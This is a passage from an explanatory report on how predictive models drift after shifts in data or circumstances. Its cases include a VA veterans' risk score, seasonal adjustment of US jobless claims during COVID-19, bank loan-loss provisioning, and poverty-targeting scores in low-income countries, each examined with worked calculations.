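|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9.99% | 3.7% | 3.76% | 48.4% | 18.2% | 89.87% |
| 2017 | 10.00% | 3.8% | 3.88% | 48.2% | 18.7% | 89.85% |
| 2018 | 9.99% | 3.9% | 3.89% | 47.3% | 18.4% | 89.79% |
| 2019 | 9.99% | 3.9% | 3.13% | 50.2% | 15.7% | 90.00% |
| 2020 | 9.99% | 3.7% | 2.97% | 47.8% | 14.2% | 89.87% |

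### How a percentile threshold hides drift

A clinic manager who received the list each week would have noticed nothing unusual, because the threshold is the 90th percentile. The list always contains about a tenth of all veterans, whether they are getting healthier or sicker.

Overall accuracy would not have helped, for a reason that takes a little algebra. Let k be the share of veterans flagged, b the share who have the outcome, and t the share who are both flagged and have it. The false positives are then k − t and the missed cases are b − t. Everyone else is a correct decision, so

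accuracy = 1 − (k − t) − (b − t) = 1 − k − b + 2t

Between 2016 and 2020, k did not change, b fell by 0.79 percentage points and t fell by 0.40 points. Twice the fall in t is 0.80 points, which almost exactly cancels the fall in b. This will happen in any system that flags a fixed share of people and catches about half the cases, however common the outcome becomes. Precision is t/k, so with k fixed it falls in proportion to t.

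*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar pattern in a set of models that predict death after surgery. It reports that the trade-off between precision and the share of deaths caught worsened drastically, while the AUC of at least one type of model hardly changed.

Using a fixed risk threshold, as Epic's customers did, would probably not have exposed the VA's problem either. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, so a fixed threshold would have flagged a similar number of people. The sepsis alerts surged because changes in the patients' records raised their scores. The veterans' predicted risks stayed much the same while fewer of them went into hospital or died, which only a comparison with outcomes can show.

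### Did the model get worse?

By the usual definition this is drift, since precision fell. Whether the model became worse at its job is another matter.

Most of the fall in precision follows from the outcome becoming about a fifth rarer, as the base-rate formula showed earlier. The percentile threshold explains most of the rest. When fewer veterans have the outcome but the list must stay the same length, it includes more veterans without the outcome. If the model had still caught 48.4% of cases in 2020 and the VA had still flagged 9.99% of veterans, precision would have been 14.4%, compared with the 14.2% calculated from the published rates. The same calculation accounts for roughly 17,000 of the 18,288 extra false positives.

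Even a perfect model's precision, with every future case on the list, would have fallen from 37.6% in 2016 to 29.7% in 2020. The actual model caught nearly the same share of cases in both years, and it caught the largest share in the 2019 scores, when precision fell most steeply.

The ranking was about as good as before, so the veterans at the top of the list were still a sensible choice for a programme with a fixed number of places. But the list became misleading for anyone who read "high risk" as a measure of how likely these veterans were to end up in hospital, or who used the length of the list to judge how much care the country's veterans needed.

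The underlying risk estimates did get worse, as the miscalibration at the highest scores shows. A crude calibration check only requires comparing the average predicted risk with the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died. The December 2019 estimates implied that about 218,000 of the 5.6 million veterans would be hospitalized or die within 90 days, but about 175,000 did. The VA could have made that comparison in the spring of 2020.

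Recalibration would correct the risk estimates, but the usual methods don't change how veterans rank, so the same tenth would stay on the list with the same precision. To change the list, the VA would have to recalibrate and then flag every veteran whose estimated risk exceeded a fixed threshold, which would shorten the list when the outcome became rarer.

Software can run the calibration check continuously. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built surgical risk models from the VA's 2013 records and ran them on about 1.6 million later operations. A monitor tracked the gap between predicted and actual outcomes and raised an alarm when recent gaps were larger than earlier ones. The software then tested whether to recalibrate the model. The model for unplanned readmission within 30 days needed recalibrating six times in ten years, including twice in 2020. The study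 was retrospective, and recalibrating for the whole population sometimes increased differences in the models' performance between groups of patients.

### Why fewer veterans had the outcome

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. Precision fell most between the 2018 and 2019 scores, from 18.4% to 15.7%, and none of their three comparisons isolates that year. The outcomes for the 2019 scores were recorded by March 2020, so most of the 90 days had passed before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March.

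Veterans did avoid hospitals once the pandemic began. *Preventive Cardiology in the Digital and COVID-19 Era* reports that VA admissions fell by an estimated 42% between March and April 2020. If admissions fell that much for the last three of the thirteen weeks, the total would drop by about 10%, but the recorded outcome fell by 20%. On this rough estimate, at least half of the fall in that first year came from something other than veterans avoiding hospitals.

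One possible explanation is the MISSION Act, under which the VA began paying for more care in community hospitals in June 2019. *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans* shows that intensive-care admissions at VA hospitals fell steadily from 62,982 in 2019 to 49,584 in 2023, while admissions that the VA paid for elsewhere rose from 143,030 to 209,953. If the score's outcome covers only VA hospitals, a veteran flagged as high risk who had a heart attack and went to a community hospital would count as a false positive. *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care* describes an earlier version of the score as giving the risk of "VHA hospitalization", which hints that only VA hospitals were covered but doesn't establish how the 2019 outcomes were counted.

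How the VA should respond depends on the cause. VA admissions fell by 49% for heart failure and 52% for stroke in the first weeks of the pandemic, as patients tried to avoid infection. A veteran with heart failure who stayed home and survived the 90 days counts as a false positive in the data, even though the model had correctly identified someone who needed care. If the VA had recalibrated the score to the new admission rate, doctors would have seen a lower risk for such patients. That figure would have been accurate for admissions but might have understated how sick the patients were.

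### Fewer visits and missing tests

The score's inputs also changed, mostly between 2019 and 2020. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 of them. Many of these record contact with the health system, such as office visits, telephone consultations, hospital admissions and days in hospital. Others are vital signs and blood tests, which can have the value "no result". These inputs would not distinguish a veteran who missed a blood test because the clinic had closed from one whose doctor had seen no need for it. Diagnoses and prescriptions changed little.

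Kolla and colleagues conclude that the shifted inputs contributed to the drift, but their experiment gives this little support. They rebuilt the model on 2016 data without the suspect inputs, removing them all together and one category at a time, and the drift was no smaller. We would expect this result if the rarer outcome caused most of the drift. Percentile ranks also change less than the estimated risks when a shift affects everyone. If all veterans make half as many visits, their estimated risks change, but their order may barely change.

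This makes the score a doubtful measure of change over time. Bhalla and Fawcett used it to track frailty among 3,532 veterans in Phoenix, aged 70 to 75, whose risk-of-death scores were at least 75. Their average score fell by 4.9 points in the year before the pandemic and rose by 0.2 in the first pandemic year, and Bhalla and Fawcett concluded that frailty had increased. But people chosen for a high score tend to have a lower one the next time, which could explain some of the first year's fall. The score is also a rank, so a group's average can rise because other veterans' estimated risks fell. Bhalla and Fawcett did not use the score for hospital admission to judge frailty, because the pandemic had reduced admissions.

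### The palliative-care measure

The VA also uses the flagged group to judge its own services. One measure is the share of these high-risk veterans who have a visit for palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. That share was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. Over the same period, false positives rose from 81.6% to 85.7% of all flagged veterans, and from 61% to 69% of those who received palliative care.

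Parikh warns in the HMP Global Learning Network interview that a measure like this could lead policymakers to think the quality of care is stable or improving when the group it describes has changed. In the published figures, about 6.1% of flagged veterans who went on to have the outcome had a palliative visit in 2018, compared with 6.0% in 2020. Among flagged veterans who did not have the outcome, the rate was about 2.2% in both years. Staff gave palliative care to each group at almost the same rate as before, and the small dip in the overall measure is about what the changed mix of veterans would produce by itself.

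The measure gave roughly the right impression this time, but it could easily have been misleading. If the VA had cut palliative care for the sickest veterans while expanding it for the rest, the measure could have stayed at 2.9% throughout. Parikh advises reassessing such measures during a disruption and suspending any that have become invalid before they influence funding.

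## Economic statistics and loan-loss models during COVID-19

The veterans' score drifted while its predicted risks stayed in their usual range. In the same months, other models had to process figures far outside their past range. Americans file about 200,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in a normal week and 400,000 or more in a recession, according to Axios' *Jobless claims aren't as low as they seemed* (2023). They filed 6 million in the week ending 28 March 2020. A formula that fits every past value closely can still be badly wrong at 6 million, because no past value was that large.

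### Jobless claims and the seasons

Unemployment insurance claims rise and fall every year with the weather, holidays and school terms. Seasonal adjustment estimates and removes this pattern, so that the remaining movements show whether the labour market is changing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*, the bureau calculates a factor for each week once a year. The Department of Labor collects the counts from the states and applies those factors as the year goes on. The factors it was using in March 2020 therefore came from data that ended before the pandemic.

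Those factors were multiplicative:

adjusted claims = actual claims / factor

A factor of 0.9 means that claims in that week usually run at 90% of their underlying level. If there are 200,000 actual claims, dividing by 0.9 gives about 222,000, so the adjustment adds 22,000. If there are 6 million, the same factor gives about 6,667,000 and adds 667,000. The alternative is an additive adjustment:

adjusted claims = actual claims − seasonal effect

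With a seasonal effect of −22,000, this adds 22,000 claims in either case.

The bureau's tests favour the multiplicative version in normal times, when seasonal swings grow with the number of claims. But people lost their jobs in March 2020 because businesses had closed, not because of the time of year, so there was no reason to expect the seasonal effect to grow thirtyfold along with claims.

The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) gives both actual and seasonally adjusted figures. The table shows two pairs of weeks in which they moved in opposite directions.

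| Week ending | Actual claims | Change on the week | Adjusted claims | Change on the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | 6,015,821 | | 6,867,000 | |
| 4 April 2020 | 6,203,359 | +187,538 | 6,606,000 | −261,000 |
| 22 August 2020 | 825,761 | | 1,011,000 | |
| 29 August 2020 | 833,352 | +7,591 | 881,000 | −130,000 |

In the first pair, the seasonal factors allowed for a 7.2% rise in claims. That would be about 14,000 claims in a week of 200,000, but here it was 432,645. Claims actually rose by less than that, so the adjusted figures showed a fall.

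*Progress* (Douglass and Yawitz, 2020), a note for the investment firm NISA, estimates that the adjustment had added more than 4.6 million claims to the total since March. The adjusted figures for those weeks add up to about 58 million, so by this estimate they overstated the number of claims by nearly 9%.

### The switch to additive factors

The Department of Labor switched from multiplicative to additive factors on 3 September 2020, on the bureau's recommendation. It explained in that day's release that multiplicative factors can systematically adjust a series by too much or too little after a large shift in its level.

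The correction itself produced a misleading fall (the second pair in the table). The Department applied the new method to the latest week but not to earlier weeks, so the headline figure dropped by 130,000 in a week when actual claims rose. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* used a consistent method across the weeks and found a rise, to 883,000. The Department later extended the additive method back to March 2020, which moved the peak of the adjusted series. The peak was originally in the last week of March, but Axios' *Amazing number* (2022) gives the record as 6.1 million in the first week of April.

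The Bureau of Labor Statistics also had to intervene in other statistics. *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the bureau switched its monthly surveys of unemployment and job openings to additive models without waiting for the usual year-end review. Staff also marked many pandemic figures as outliers to exclude them from the calculation of the seasonal pattern. Otherwise, a formula based on recent data might treat one April's disastrous job losses as normal for April. The bureau concedes that deciding what counts as an outlier involves "some art in addition to science".

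### A less obvious error in 2022

Something similar seems to have happened to the jobless claims two years later. In April 2022 the Department of Labor judged that the worst disruption was over and went back to multiplicative factors. In the release announcing the change, it reported 166,000 claims for the week ending 2 April, which Axios described as the fewest in 54 years. A year later, the Department listed 214,000 claims for the same week.

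The Department first published a figure of 202,000 for the week before. It cut this to 171,000 when it replaced its emergency method with the normal one, then raised it to 214,000 in 2023. The emergency method's figure was closer to the final one than the normal method's was.

The Department attributes the 2023 revision to changes in which observations it treated as outliers. The seasonal factor, which is actual claims divided by adjusted claims, was 0.94 for the first week of April 2020, as calculated before the pandemic. For the same week in 2022 it was 1.16. A factor above 1 means that claims are usually high at that time of year. The 2023 revision lowered the factor for that week to 0.91. The most likely explanation is that the 2022 model had treated part of the 2020 surge as a normal seasonal increase.

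The April 2022 figure of 166,000 was 22% below the revised figure. This was proportionally a larger error than the famous one for the last week of March 2020, when the adjusted figure was 14% above the actual count. But 166,000 was believable in a strong labour market, and it stood for a year.

The figures for early 2023 puzzled people because unemployment claims stayed exceptionally low while companies were announcing layoffs. Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, predicted the revision in a note the day before it came out. The revision raised the average for the first three months of 2023 from 194,000 to 220,000 claims a week. Walker observed that the higher figures fitted better with the layoff notices companies had been filing.

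The bureau replaced the type of model in March 2024 and revised the factors again in March 2025, going back to 2020. It will no longer revise the figures from late March 2020 to mid-June 2021, which remain on the additive method.

### The loan losses that did not come

Banks ran into a different problem. A bank expects some borrowers not to repay, and accounting rules require it to set money aside for those losses in advance. The amount it adds in a year is called a provision, and it comes out of that year's profit. A simple version of the estimate is

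expected loss = chance of default × share lost in a default × amount lent

A hypothetical bank has lent £10 billion. In a normal year 2% of its loans default and it loses 40% of the money lent in each, so it expects to lose £80 million. In its records, the default rate rises by half a percentage point for every point on the unemployment rate. If unemployment rises by eight points, a model based on those records predicts a default rate of 6% and a loss of £240 million.

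In 2020 governments supported incomes and guaranteed loans to businesses, and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. People who lost their jobs could often keep up with their debts, so a given unemployment rate now implied fewer defaults than before. This relationship shift occurred while unemployment figures were also outside the range of the data used to build the models.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, publishes the totals for the United States in its *Quarterly Banking Profile*. Write-offs in the table are loans the banks gave up on, minus any money they later recovered.

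| American banks | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | $132.3 billion | −$31.0 billion |
| Write-offs | $54.1 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Write-offs as a share of loans | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| Reserves at year-end as a share of loans | 2.18% | 1.58% |

The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* puts the write-off rate for 2019 at 0.52%, so banks lost no more in the first year of the pandemic than in the year before. The negative provision in 2021 means they took back money they had set aside earlier. Schroeder reported for Reuters that the losses banks feared had not happened.

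The gap between provisions and write-offs in 2020 overstates the models' error. Reserves cover losses in later years too, and a careful bank allows for the chance of a much worse recession than the one that occurs. Provisions also include managers' judgement. The reversal of provisions in 2021 is better evidence that banks had set aside too much, although in April 2020 nobody knew how generous government support would be or how long it would last.

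The errors then seemed to change direction. *From one extreme to another* (2021), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the models that had led banks to set aside too much for loan losses in 2020 were producing figures that lenders judged too low as economies recovered. A model that had learned to expect fewer defaults when the economy improved would predict very few after such a fast recovery. Banks had reason to doubt these predictions. Support was ending, and borrowers with permission to skip payments could not fall behind on them, so some weak borrowers may have looked healthy in the data. But the lenders' opinion doesn't prove that the models were wrong this time, and American write-offs in 2021 were half those of 2020.

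### How many banks noticed

In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*). *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Thew, Gharbawi and Bholat) gives the sample as 26 banks with about 88% of all UK bank assets, so 35% is roughly nine banks.

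Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was large movements in measures such as unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, so banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well. The Bank describes the problem as both "data drift" and "concept drift", which correspond roughly to input shift and relationship shift.

The survey did not measure how much performance fell or what it cost. It also relied on what banks knew about their own models, so a bank that wasn't checking a model closely could have reported no change.

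Small banks in particular were making more use of models from outside suppliers. Bholat and colleagues warn that such a model is harder to monitor when the people who know how it works are outside the bank. If many banks buy the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, and so may government offices that share a supplier.

### Correcting the models by hand

Bank staff changed their models' results instead of waiting for better models. They usually added an amount for a risk the model could not represent. If the hypothetical bank's model went back to predicting a loss of £80 million in 2021, a committee might add £20 million for loans to hotels that had survived on government support. Bankers call this an overlay or a post-model adjustment.

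In March 2020, the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules used in the UK and many other countries, recognised that banks would find it hard to build the pandemic and government support into their loan-loss models. It expected banks to consider adjustments outside the models instead, according to EY's *IASB and regulators highlight IFRS 9 ECL requirements during the coronavirus pandemic* (2020).

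In a letter about auditors' reports on banks, the Bank of England (2021) calculates that these adjustments led banks to hold about 21% more for loan losses, on average, than their models predicted at June 2021.

UK banks had released only £0.9 billion of the £22 billion they set aside earlier in the pandemic, according to Santander's summary of a December 2021 Bank of England report. Their total provisions were £31.4 billion, more than their models implied. If the 21% still applied, about £5.4 billion of that came from people's judgement rather than the models.

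### Why people caught these errors

Anyone could check the adjusted jobless claims against the actual claims on the day they were published, because both were in the same public release. Auto Finance News reports that the two usually moved together, and that many economists turned to the unadjusted figures when the two diverged. Banks at first had less data to check their loan-loss models against, but missed payments and write-offs followed within months. A government may have to wait for a new household survey to find out whether its poverty estimates still hold in a pandemic.

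The size of the error also made it easier to notice, as it had with the sepsis alerts. Something was clearly wrong when the adjustment added 851,000 claims in a week, four times the usual total. The 2022 error stayed within the normal range, so people had to compare the claims with a separate source, the layoff notices, to spot it.

Someone had to notice that the formula was failing, understand why, and have the authority to change it. The bureau's statisticians knew that a multiplicative factor assumes seasonal swings grow with the level of claims, and they knew from the news that this surge wasn't seasonal. Even so, the Department used the old factors for more than five months after the first huge count, because it normally reviewed them once a year. A state that has automated this work could apply an outdated factor every Thursday without any technical fault. It would need a rule for when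 to depart from the annual schedule, and a person or system authorized to do so.

### The cost of overriding a model

A manual correction can also be wrong, and it is harder to test than a model. The hypothetical committee did not use a formula to reach its £20 million, so an auditor has nothing to run on old data. Another bank with the same loans might have added nothing, or £50 million. McKinsey's *IFRS 9 models in financial instruments and impairment regulations* found that the cost of expected losses varied considerably between banks during the pandemic, partly because some had made riskier loans but also because they measured the losses differently.

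Bank managers who decide how much to add to a model's estimate of loan losses also have an interest in the result, because adding to reserves reduces this year's profit before tax and releasing them increases it. American banks' profits before tax rose by about $168 billion in 2021, and the fall in provisions accounted for $163.3 billion of that.

In its letter, the Bank of England calls adjustments based on expert judgement "crucial", asks for high-quality governance of them, and looks to banks' plans for rebuilding the models in the longer term. A bank that records the model's original figure beside the adjusted one can later check which was closer to the actual losses. If the adjusted figures were consistently closer, the next model should include what the staff knew.

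## Poverty scores that decide who receives aid

A government that pays cash aid to its poorest households doesn't automatically find out whether its estimates were right, as a bank does when borrowers miss payments. It would have to measure how much each household spends, which takes an interview of two or three hours. In many low- and middle-income countries most people work informally, so tax records don't show who is poor either. Officials therefore use a proxy means test, which estimates each household's spending from things that are easier to see, such as its roof, and pay the households with the lowest estimates. According to *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023), these tests are used in more than fifty countries with a combined population of over a billion.

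### From a roof to a poverty score

Statisticians first interview a sample of households, usually 5,000 to 20,000, about everything they consume. They also record 10 to 50 simple characteristics, such as the number of children, the material of the floor, and whether the family has a toilet or a radio. A model, traditionally a linear regression, then learns how spending goes with those characteristics:

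log(spending per person) = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + … + ε

Each x is a characteristic, each β is its weight, and ε is the part of spending that the characteristics don't explain. Next, in a "sweep", interviewers go door to door through all or part of the country and record the same characteristics, without the long spending questions, for every household that might qualify. The resulting list is the social registry. Software uses the weights to estimate each registered household's spending, and the programme pays those with the lowest estimates, up to a cutoff.

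The scores contain many errors even when they are new. Suppose a programme pays the 30% of households with the lowest scores. Its targeting error is the share of those households that are not among the poorest 30%, or one minus the precision. This is also the share of the poorest 30% who are left out, because each better-off household that is paid takes a poor household's place. A lottery would have a targeting error of 70%. Aiken and colleagues found an average of 42.4% for up-to-date scores in four African countries. For programmes aimed at the poorest 20%, *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken, 2024) gives a typical range of 35% to 55%.

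Most large programmes plan to collect new data every two or three years, but the usual gap is five to eight years. The main obstacle is the cost of the sweep, which is about $31 million in the median country, compared with $1.3 million for the sample survey.

### How fast the scores go out of date

The published abstract of *Moving targets* reports that the targeting error rises by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. A longer draft, marked as preliminary, extends the work to six countries (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda). For a programme aimed at the poorest 30%, it reports a 37% error with fresh scores and the same yearly rise.

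The researchers used surveys that interviewed the same households three to five times between 2008 and 2019. They trained a model on three-quarters of the households in one round and scored the remaining quarter from their answers in that round. They then compared the scores with those households' spending in later rounds, up to ten years on. They repeated the exercise with 100 random splits of the households so that the result would not depend on one lucky split.

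At this rate the error reaches about 45.5% after five years. In a programme the size of Mexico's PROGRESA, which paid about 2.6 million households, the rise alone would mean that the programme pays roughly 200,000 more households by mistake and misses as many more poor households. Countries differed widely from the average. The error rose by 0.8 points a year in Tanzania and 3.9 in Uganda, although the Tanzanian figure comes from only 424 households.

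More sophisticated models did not lose accuracy more slowly. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, started with an error about two points lower than the standard regression. Its error then rose by 1.9 points a year, compared with 1.7 for the regression. After a little over a year without retraining, a gradient boosting model would therefore be less accurate than a regression trained on fresh data.

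Programme staff would not see any of this in their payment records, because the list of recipients, like the VA's list of high-risk veterans, stays the same length no matter how many of the wrong people are on it.

### Stale data and stale models

A poverty score can be wrong because the household's record is out of date or because the model's weights are. Records go out of date quickly. Aiken and colleagues cite a study of Rwanda in which 99.9% of households changed in at least one registry characteristic within four years, and 87% changed in size. The weights go out of date through relationship shift. Owning a mobile phone might be a sign that a family is fairly comfortable at the time of one survey, but a poor guide to its means ten years later, when most poor households own one.

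Stale records are harder to classify because the families' characteristics have changed, as in an input shift, but the registry still holds the old ones. The model receives the same inputs as before, so a statistical monitor of those inputs would not detect the change.

To separate the two causes, the researchers combined a model from one round with household data from another and tested the scores against spending in a third. For a programme covering 30% of households, their estimate of the added error, in percentage points, is

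added error = 1.85u + 0.65v − 0.15uv

where u is the age of the household data in years and v is the age of the model. Stale data therefore does nearly three times as much damage per year as a stale model. The two rates sum to 2.5 points, well above the 1.7 that the researchers measured when everything aged together, because the last term reduces the total when both are old. The table applies the formula to a system that has gone five years without an update.

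| | Five-year-old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old household data | 8.75 points | 9.25 points |
| New household data | 3.25 points | 0 points |

A sweep alone removes more than half of the added error. Retraining the model alone removes none of it, and on these estimates makes the scores very slightly worse. The phone example suggests why. If the registry recorded five years ago that a family owned a phone, that family was probably comfortable at the time, and the old model, which matches data of that age, scores the family accordingly. A new model gives the record little weight because phones are now common, even though the record still contains useful information about that family.

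This matters because retraining the model is cheaper than updating the registry. A government could run a new sample survey every year, report truthfully that its model was up to date, and still pay the wrong households because the registry was five years old. The half-point difference in the table is too small to take literally, and the formula should not be used for much longer periods. Under the formula, the added error peaks after about eight years and then falls, but this pattern comes from the curve the researchers chose to fit and is not evidence that very old scores become more accurate again.

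When a government retrains its model, it usually estimates all the weights again from the new survey. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) argues that this discards information from earlier surveys. It proposes a Bayesian method that starts from the previous weights and updates them with the new data. This should help most when the new survey is small and conditions have changed gradually. After an abrupt change, the method could keep the new weights too close to the old ones.

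### What an update is worth

Aiken and colleagues treat the timing of updates as a choice between two costs. Frequent surveys cost money, while infrequent ones let more of the benefits go to households that should not get them. If a government updates the data and the model together every n years, the yearly cost for each household in the registry is

(cost of sweep + cost of sample survey) / n + average added error × average benefit

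The average benefit is the programme's benefit spending divided by the number of registered households, including those that receive nothing. In 2015 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, the median sweep costs $13.31 per registered household and the median sample survey $3.33. Across thirteen real programmes, the median benefit is $261 a year. The table puts these figures into the formula. Under a three-year cycle, for example, the scores are new in the first year, one year old in the second and two years old in the third, and the added error is the average over those years.

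| Years between updates | Surveys, per year | Benefits misdirected because of ageing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.60 | $0 | $16.60 |
| 2 | $8.30 | $3.10 | $11.40 |
| 3 | $5.50 | $5.90 | $11.40 |
| 5 | $3.30 | $10.70 | $14.00 |
| 8 | $2.10 | $16.00 | $18.10 |

Updating every two or three years is cheapest for this programme, and waiting eight years costs more than doing a full update every year. The best interval depends mainly on how much money is at stake. The researchers recommend one to three years for ten of the thirteen programmes. They recommend ten years for a small programme in Benin that spends $20 a year per registered household.

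The formula counts every payment to a household above the cutoff as wasted, though a family just above the line may be hardly better off than one just below it. The researchers also ran a version that values a dollar more the poorer its recipient is and pays for surveys out of a fixed aid budget. In that version, even more frequent updates were best. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared spending on better scores with spending on the aid itself.

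If frequent updates are worth their cost, a likely reason for the long delays is that a survey sweep appears in the budget as a single large expense, while the cost of misdirected benefits doesn't appear at all. Aiken and colleagues suggest that programmes pay into a protected survey fund every year to spread the cost of the sweep.

### Studies that found less decay

Aiken and colleagues list two studies that found no deterioration in these scores. Klasen and Lange (2015) saw no increase in errors from a three-year-old model in Bolivia, and a World Bank team saw none from quarter to quarter over nine months in Sri Lanka. Neither result differs much from the six-country estimates. The formula predicts about two points of added error from a three-year-old model, and slightly less when both parts have aged nine months. A survey of ordinary size in one country could easily miss a change that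 small.

Brown and colleagues (2018) found a much larger effect in five African countries, seven to nine points within one or two years. But they tested the new model on the same households they used to build it, which makes a model look better than it is, so they overstated the decline.

A study in Burkina Faso tracked the scores alongside an alternative method, in which residents judge which of their neighbours are poor. In 2007 officials wanted to offer half-price health insurance to the poorest 30% of households in each village and urban neighbourhood around the town of Nouna. Each community met to discuss what made a household poor, then elected three residents who knew the community well. The three separately sorted cards with household names from poorest to richest, and the programme combined their choices. The process took about half a day per community.

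Researchers had also surveyed spending in the area, so they could calculate which households a proxy means test would have picked and follow both groups. *The dynamics of poverty targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2023) reports that the test was better than the communities at identifying households that were poor at the time, but that the two methods did equally well after 12 and 30 months. Their 2020 working paper, *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, had found the communities more accurate at 12 months, with the test's error rate 12% higher. The published version makes a more cautious claim, which seems appropriate for a sample of 675 households.

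The aid itself is unlikely to have distorted the comparison by lifting out of poverty the families that communities chose. Few families took up the insurance, and the discount on it was worth about 1% of a person's yearly spending.

In the working paper, adding the community's choice to 26 recorded household characteristics improved predictions of who would be poor a year later by 25%, but did not improve predictions of who was poor at the time. Neighbours may know that a man's health is failing or that a son is about to start sending money home, which a question about the roof would not reveal. Community selection has its own weaknesses, including favouritism by local leaders. But aid commonly arrives a year or more after selection, and by then the test may have lost its initial advantage over community selection.

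### When poverty jumps and the roof stays the same

The errors described so far build up gradually, but a lockdown or a war can make many households poor within weeks. The evidence on how the models perform after such shocks comes from a slightly different use of them, estimating the national poverty rate between full spending surveys. Low-income countries run these surveys about once every seven years. In between, statisticians ask a new sample of households 10 to 20 short questions, often by phone, and apply a model trained on the last full survey. This is called survey-to-survey imputation.

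Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026), in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*, tested it on pairs of full surveys, so they knew the true poverty rate at both dates. They compared a linear regression with three more flexible methods, including deep learning. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* summarises the results. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the COVID-19 lockdowns, but models that used only slow-moving characteristics, such as housing, education and household size, predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% in 2011–12 to 54.5% in 2016–17, but the same kind of model estimated the later rate at between 34% and 43%.

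A little algebra shows why the choice of algorithm made so little difference. Let f(x) be a model's estimate of the chance that a household with characteristics x is poor. The predicted poverty rate is the average of f(x) over all households:

predicted rate = Σ f(x) · P(x)

When a family loses its income in a lockdown, its roof, schooling and, for a while, number of members stay the same. P(x) therefore doesn't change, and neither does the predicted poverty rate, whether f is a simple regression or a neural network. If housing and schooling keep improving slowly while incomes collapse, the model will predict less poverty, which is probably what happened in Uganda.

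Including a variable that changes quickly can solve the problem. The researchers added questions such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, or how it rated its own economic situation. Suppose half of all households ate meat last week, and 10% of those households are poor, compared with 60% of the others. The poverty rate is 35%. After a shock, only a fifth of households eat meat. If the poverty rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate is now 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%. A model that used only roof data would still give 35%. For that model, the shock is a relationship shift, because households with the same roof are now more likely to be poor. Adding meat consumption to the model makes the shock an input shift, which the model can handle.

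With such questions added, the linear regression estimated poverty rates of 21.2% for Uganda and 53.3% for Afghanistan, both within about a point of the truth. In a simulation where true poverty was 84%, the estimate was 46% without the fast-changing question, and adding it removed almost all of the error. The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, since the researchers designed the artificial data. The real surveys are better evidence, but they cover only three countries. In the third, Rwanda, every model did well without the extra questions, because housing and possessions improved along with spending as living standards rose between 2005 and 2011.

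The remedy depends on a stable link between the answers and poverty. If a cattle disease left no meat in the markets, rich families would stop eating it too, and the model would show a false surge in poverty. Families also eat more of some foods as they get poorer, because they substitute them for better ones. The World Bank advises checking that consumption of each item rises and falls with other kinds of consumption and with the wider economy.

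It is also difficult to use such questions to decide who receives aid, because nobody can verify what a family ate last week, and a family that knows its payment depends on the answer has a reason to say it went without. Proxy means tests rely on roofs and floors partly because an interviewer can see them. An anonymous national survey doesn't create that incentive, so a government could use the quick questions there to learn that poverty has jumped and where, then send interviewers or ask communities to find the households in need.

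### A contest to predict poverty in 2022

A statistician who has built several models may not know which one is good. This problem arose in a contest held by the World Bank and DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions. Entrants trained models on three surveys that included spending, then predicted poverty in three later surveys from which the organisers had removed the spending data. During the contest, entrants could see their scores on data from 2015 to 2018. The final ranking used data from 2022, after the pandemic, and each entrant had to choose one model without seeing its score on that data.

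The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports that nearly half of the competition's entrants did not choose the best model they had submitted. Of those who could have finished in the top ten with their best model, only one did. Models built on standard characteristics often implied that poverty had fallen by 2022, when it had risen. The organisers give the example of a country where people keep their jobs but real wages collapse, so a model that treats employment as a sign of being better off would predict no change in poverty.

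Some of the wrong choices were probably due to chance. When two models score almost the same, their order can reverse on any new data, even without a pandemic. Only a similar contest with practice and final data from the same year could show how much the shift contributed. The entrants were also at a disadvantage because the organisers did not tell them which country the data came from, which a government would know.

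A finance ministry that chooses a model by testing candidates on the latest complete survey is in much the same position as the entrants. The test can rule out bad models, but a small lead on pre-crisis data is weak evidence about which model will do best afterwards. The organisers recommend also checking whether a model's prediction makes economic sense, whether it changes little when the model is slightly altered, and whether it agrees with growth and labour market figures. An economist who knew that real wages had collapsed would have had good reason to doubt a model that showed poverty falling.

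## Risk scores in criminal justice

Crime and policing in American cities changed over decades, which made the change harder for officials to notice than a lockdown or a war that alters people's lives within weeks. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) reports that major types of arrest in Chicago have fallen by at least two-thirds since the 1990s. Spread over 25 years, that is about 4% a year. An official comparing each year with the one before would have had little reason to doubt a risk score, even after it had become badly wrong.

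### Chicago children born a few years apart

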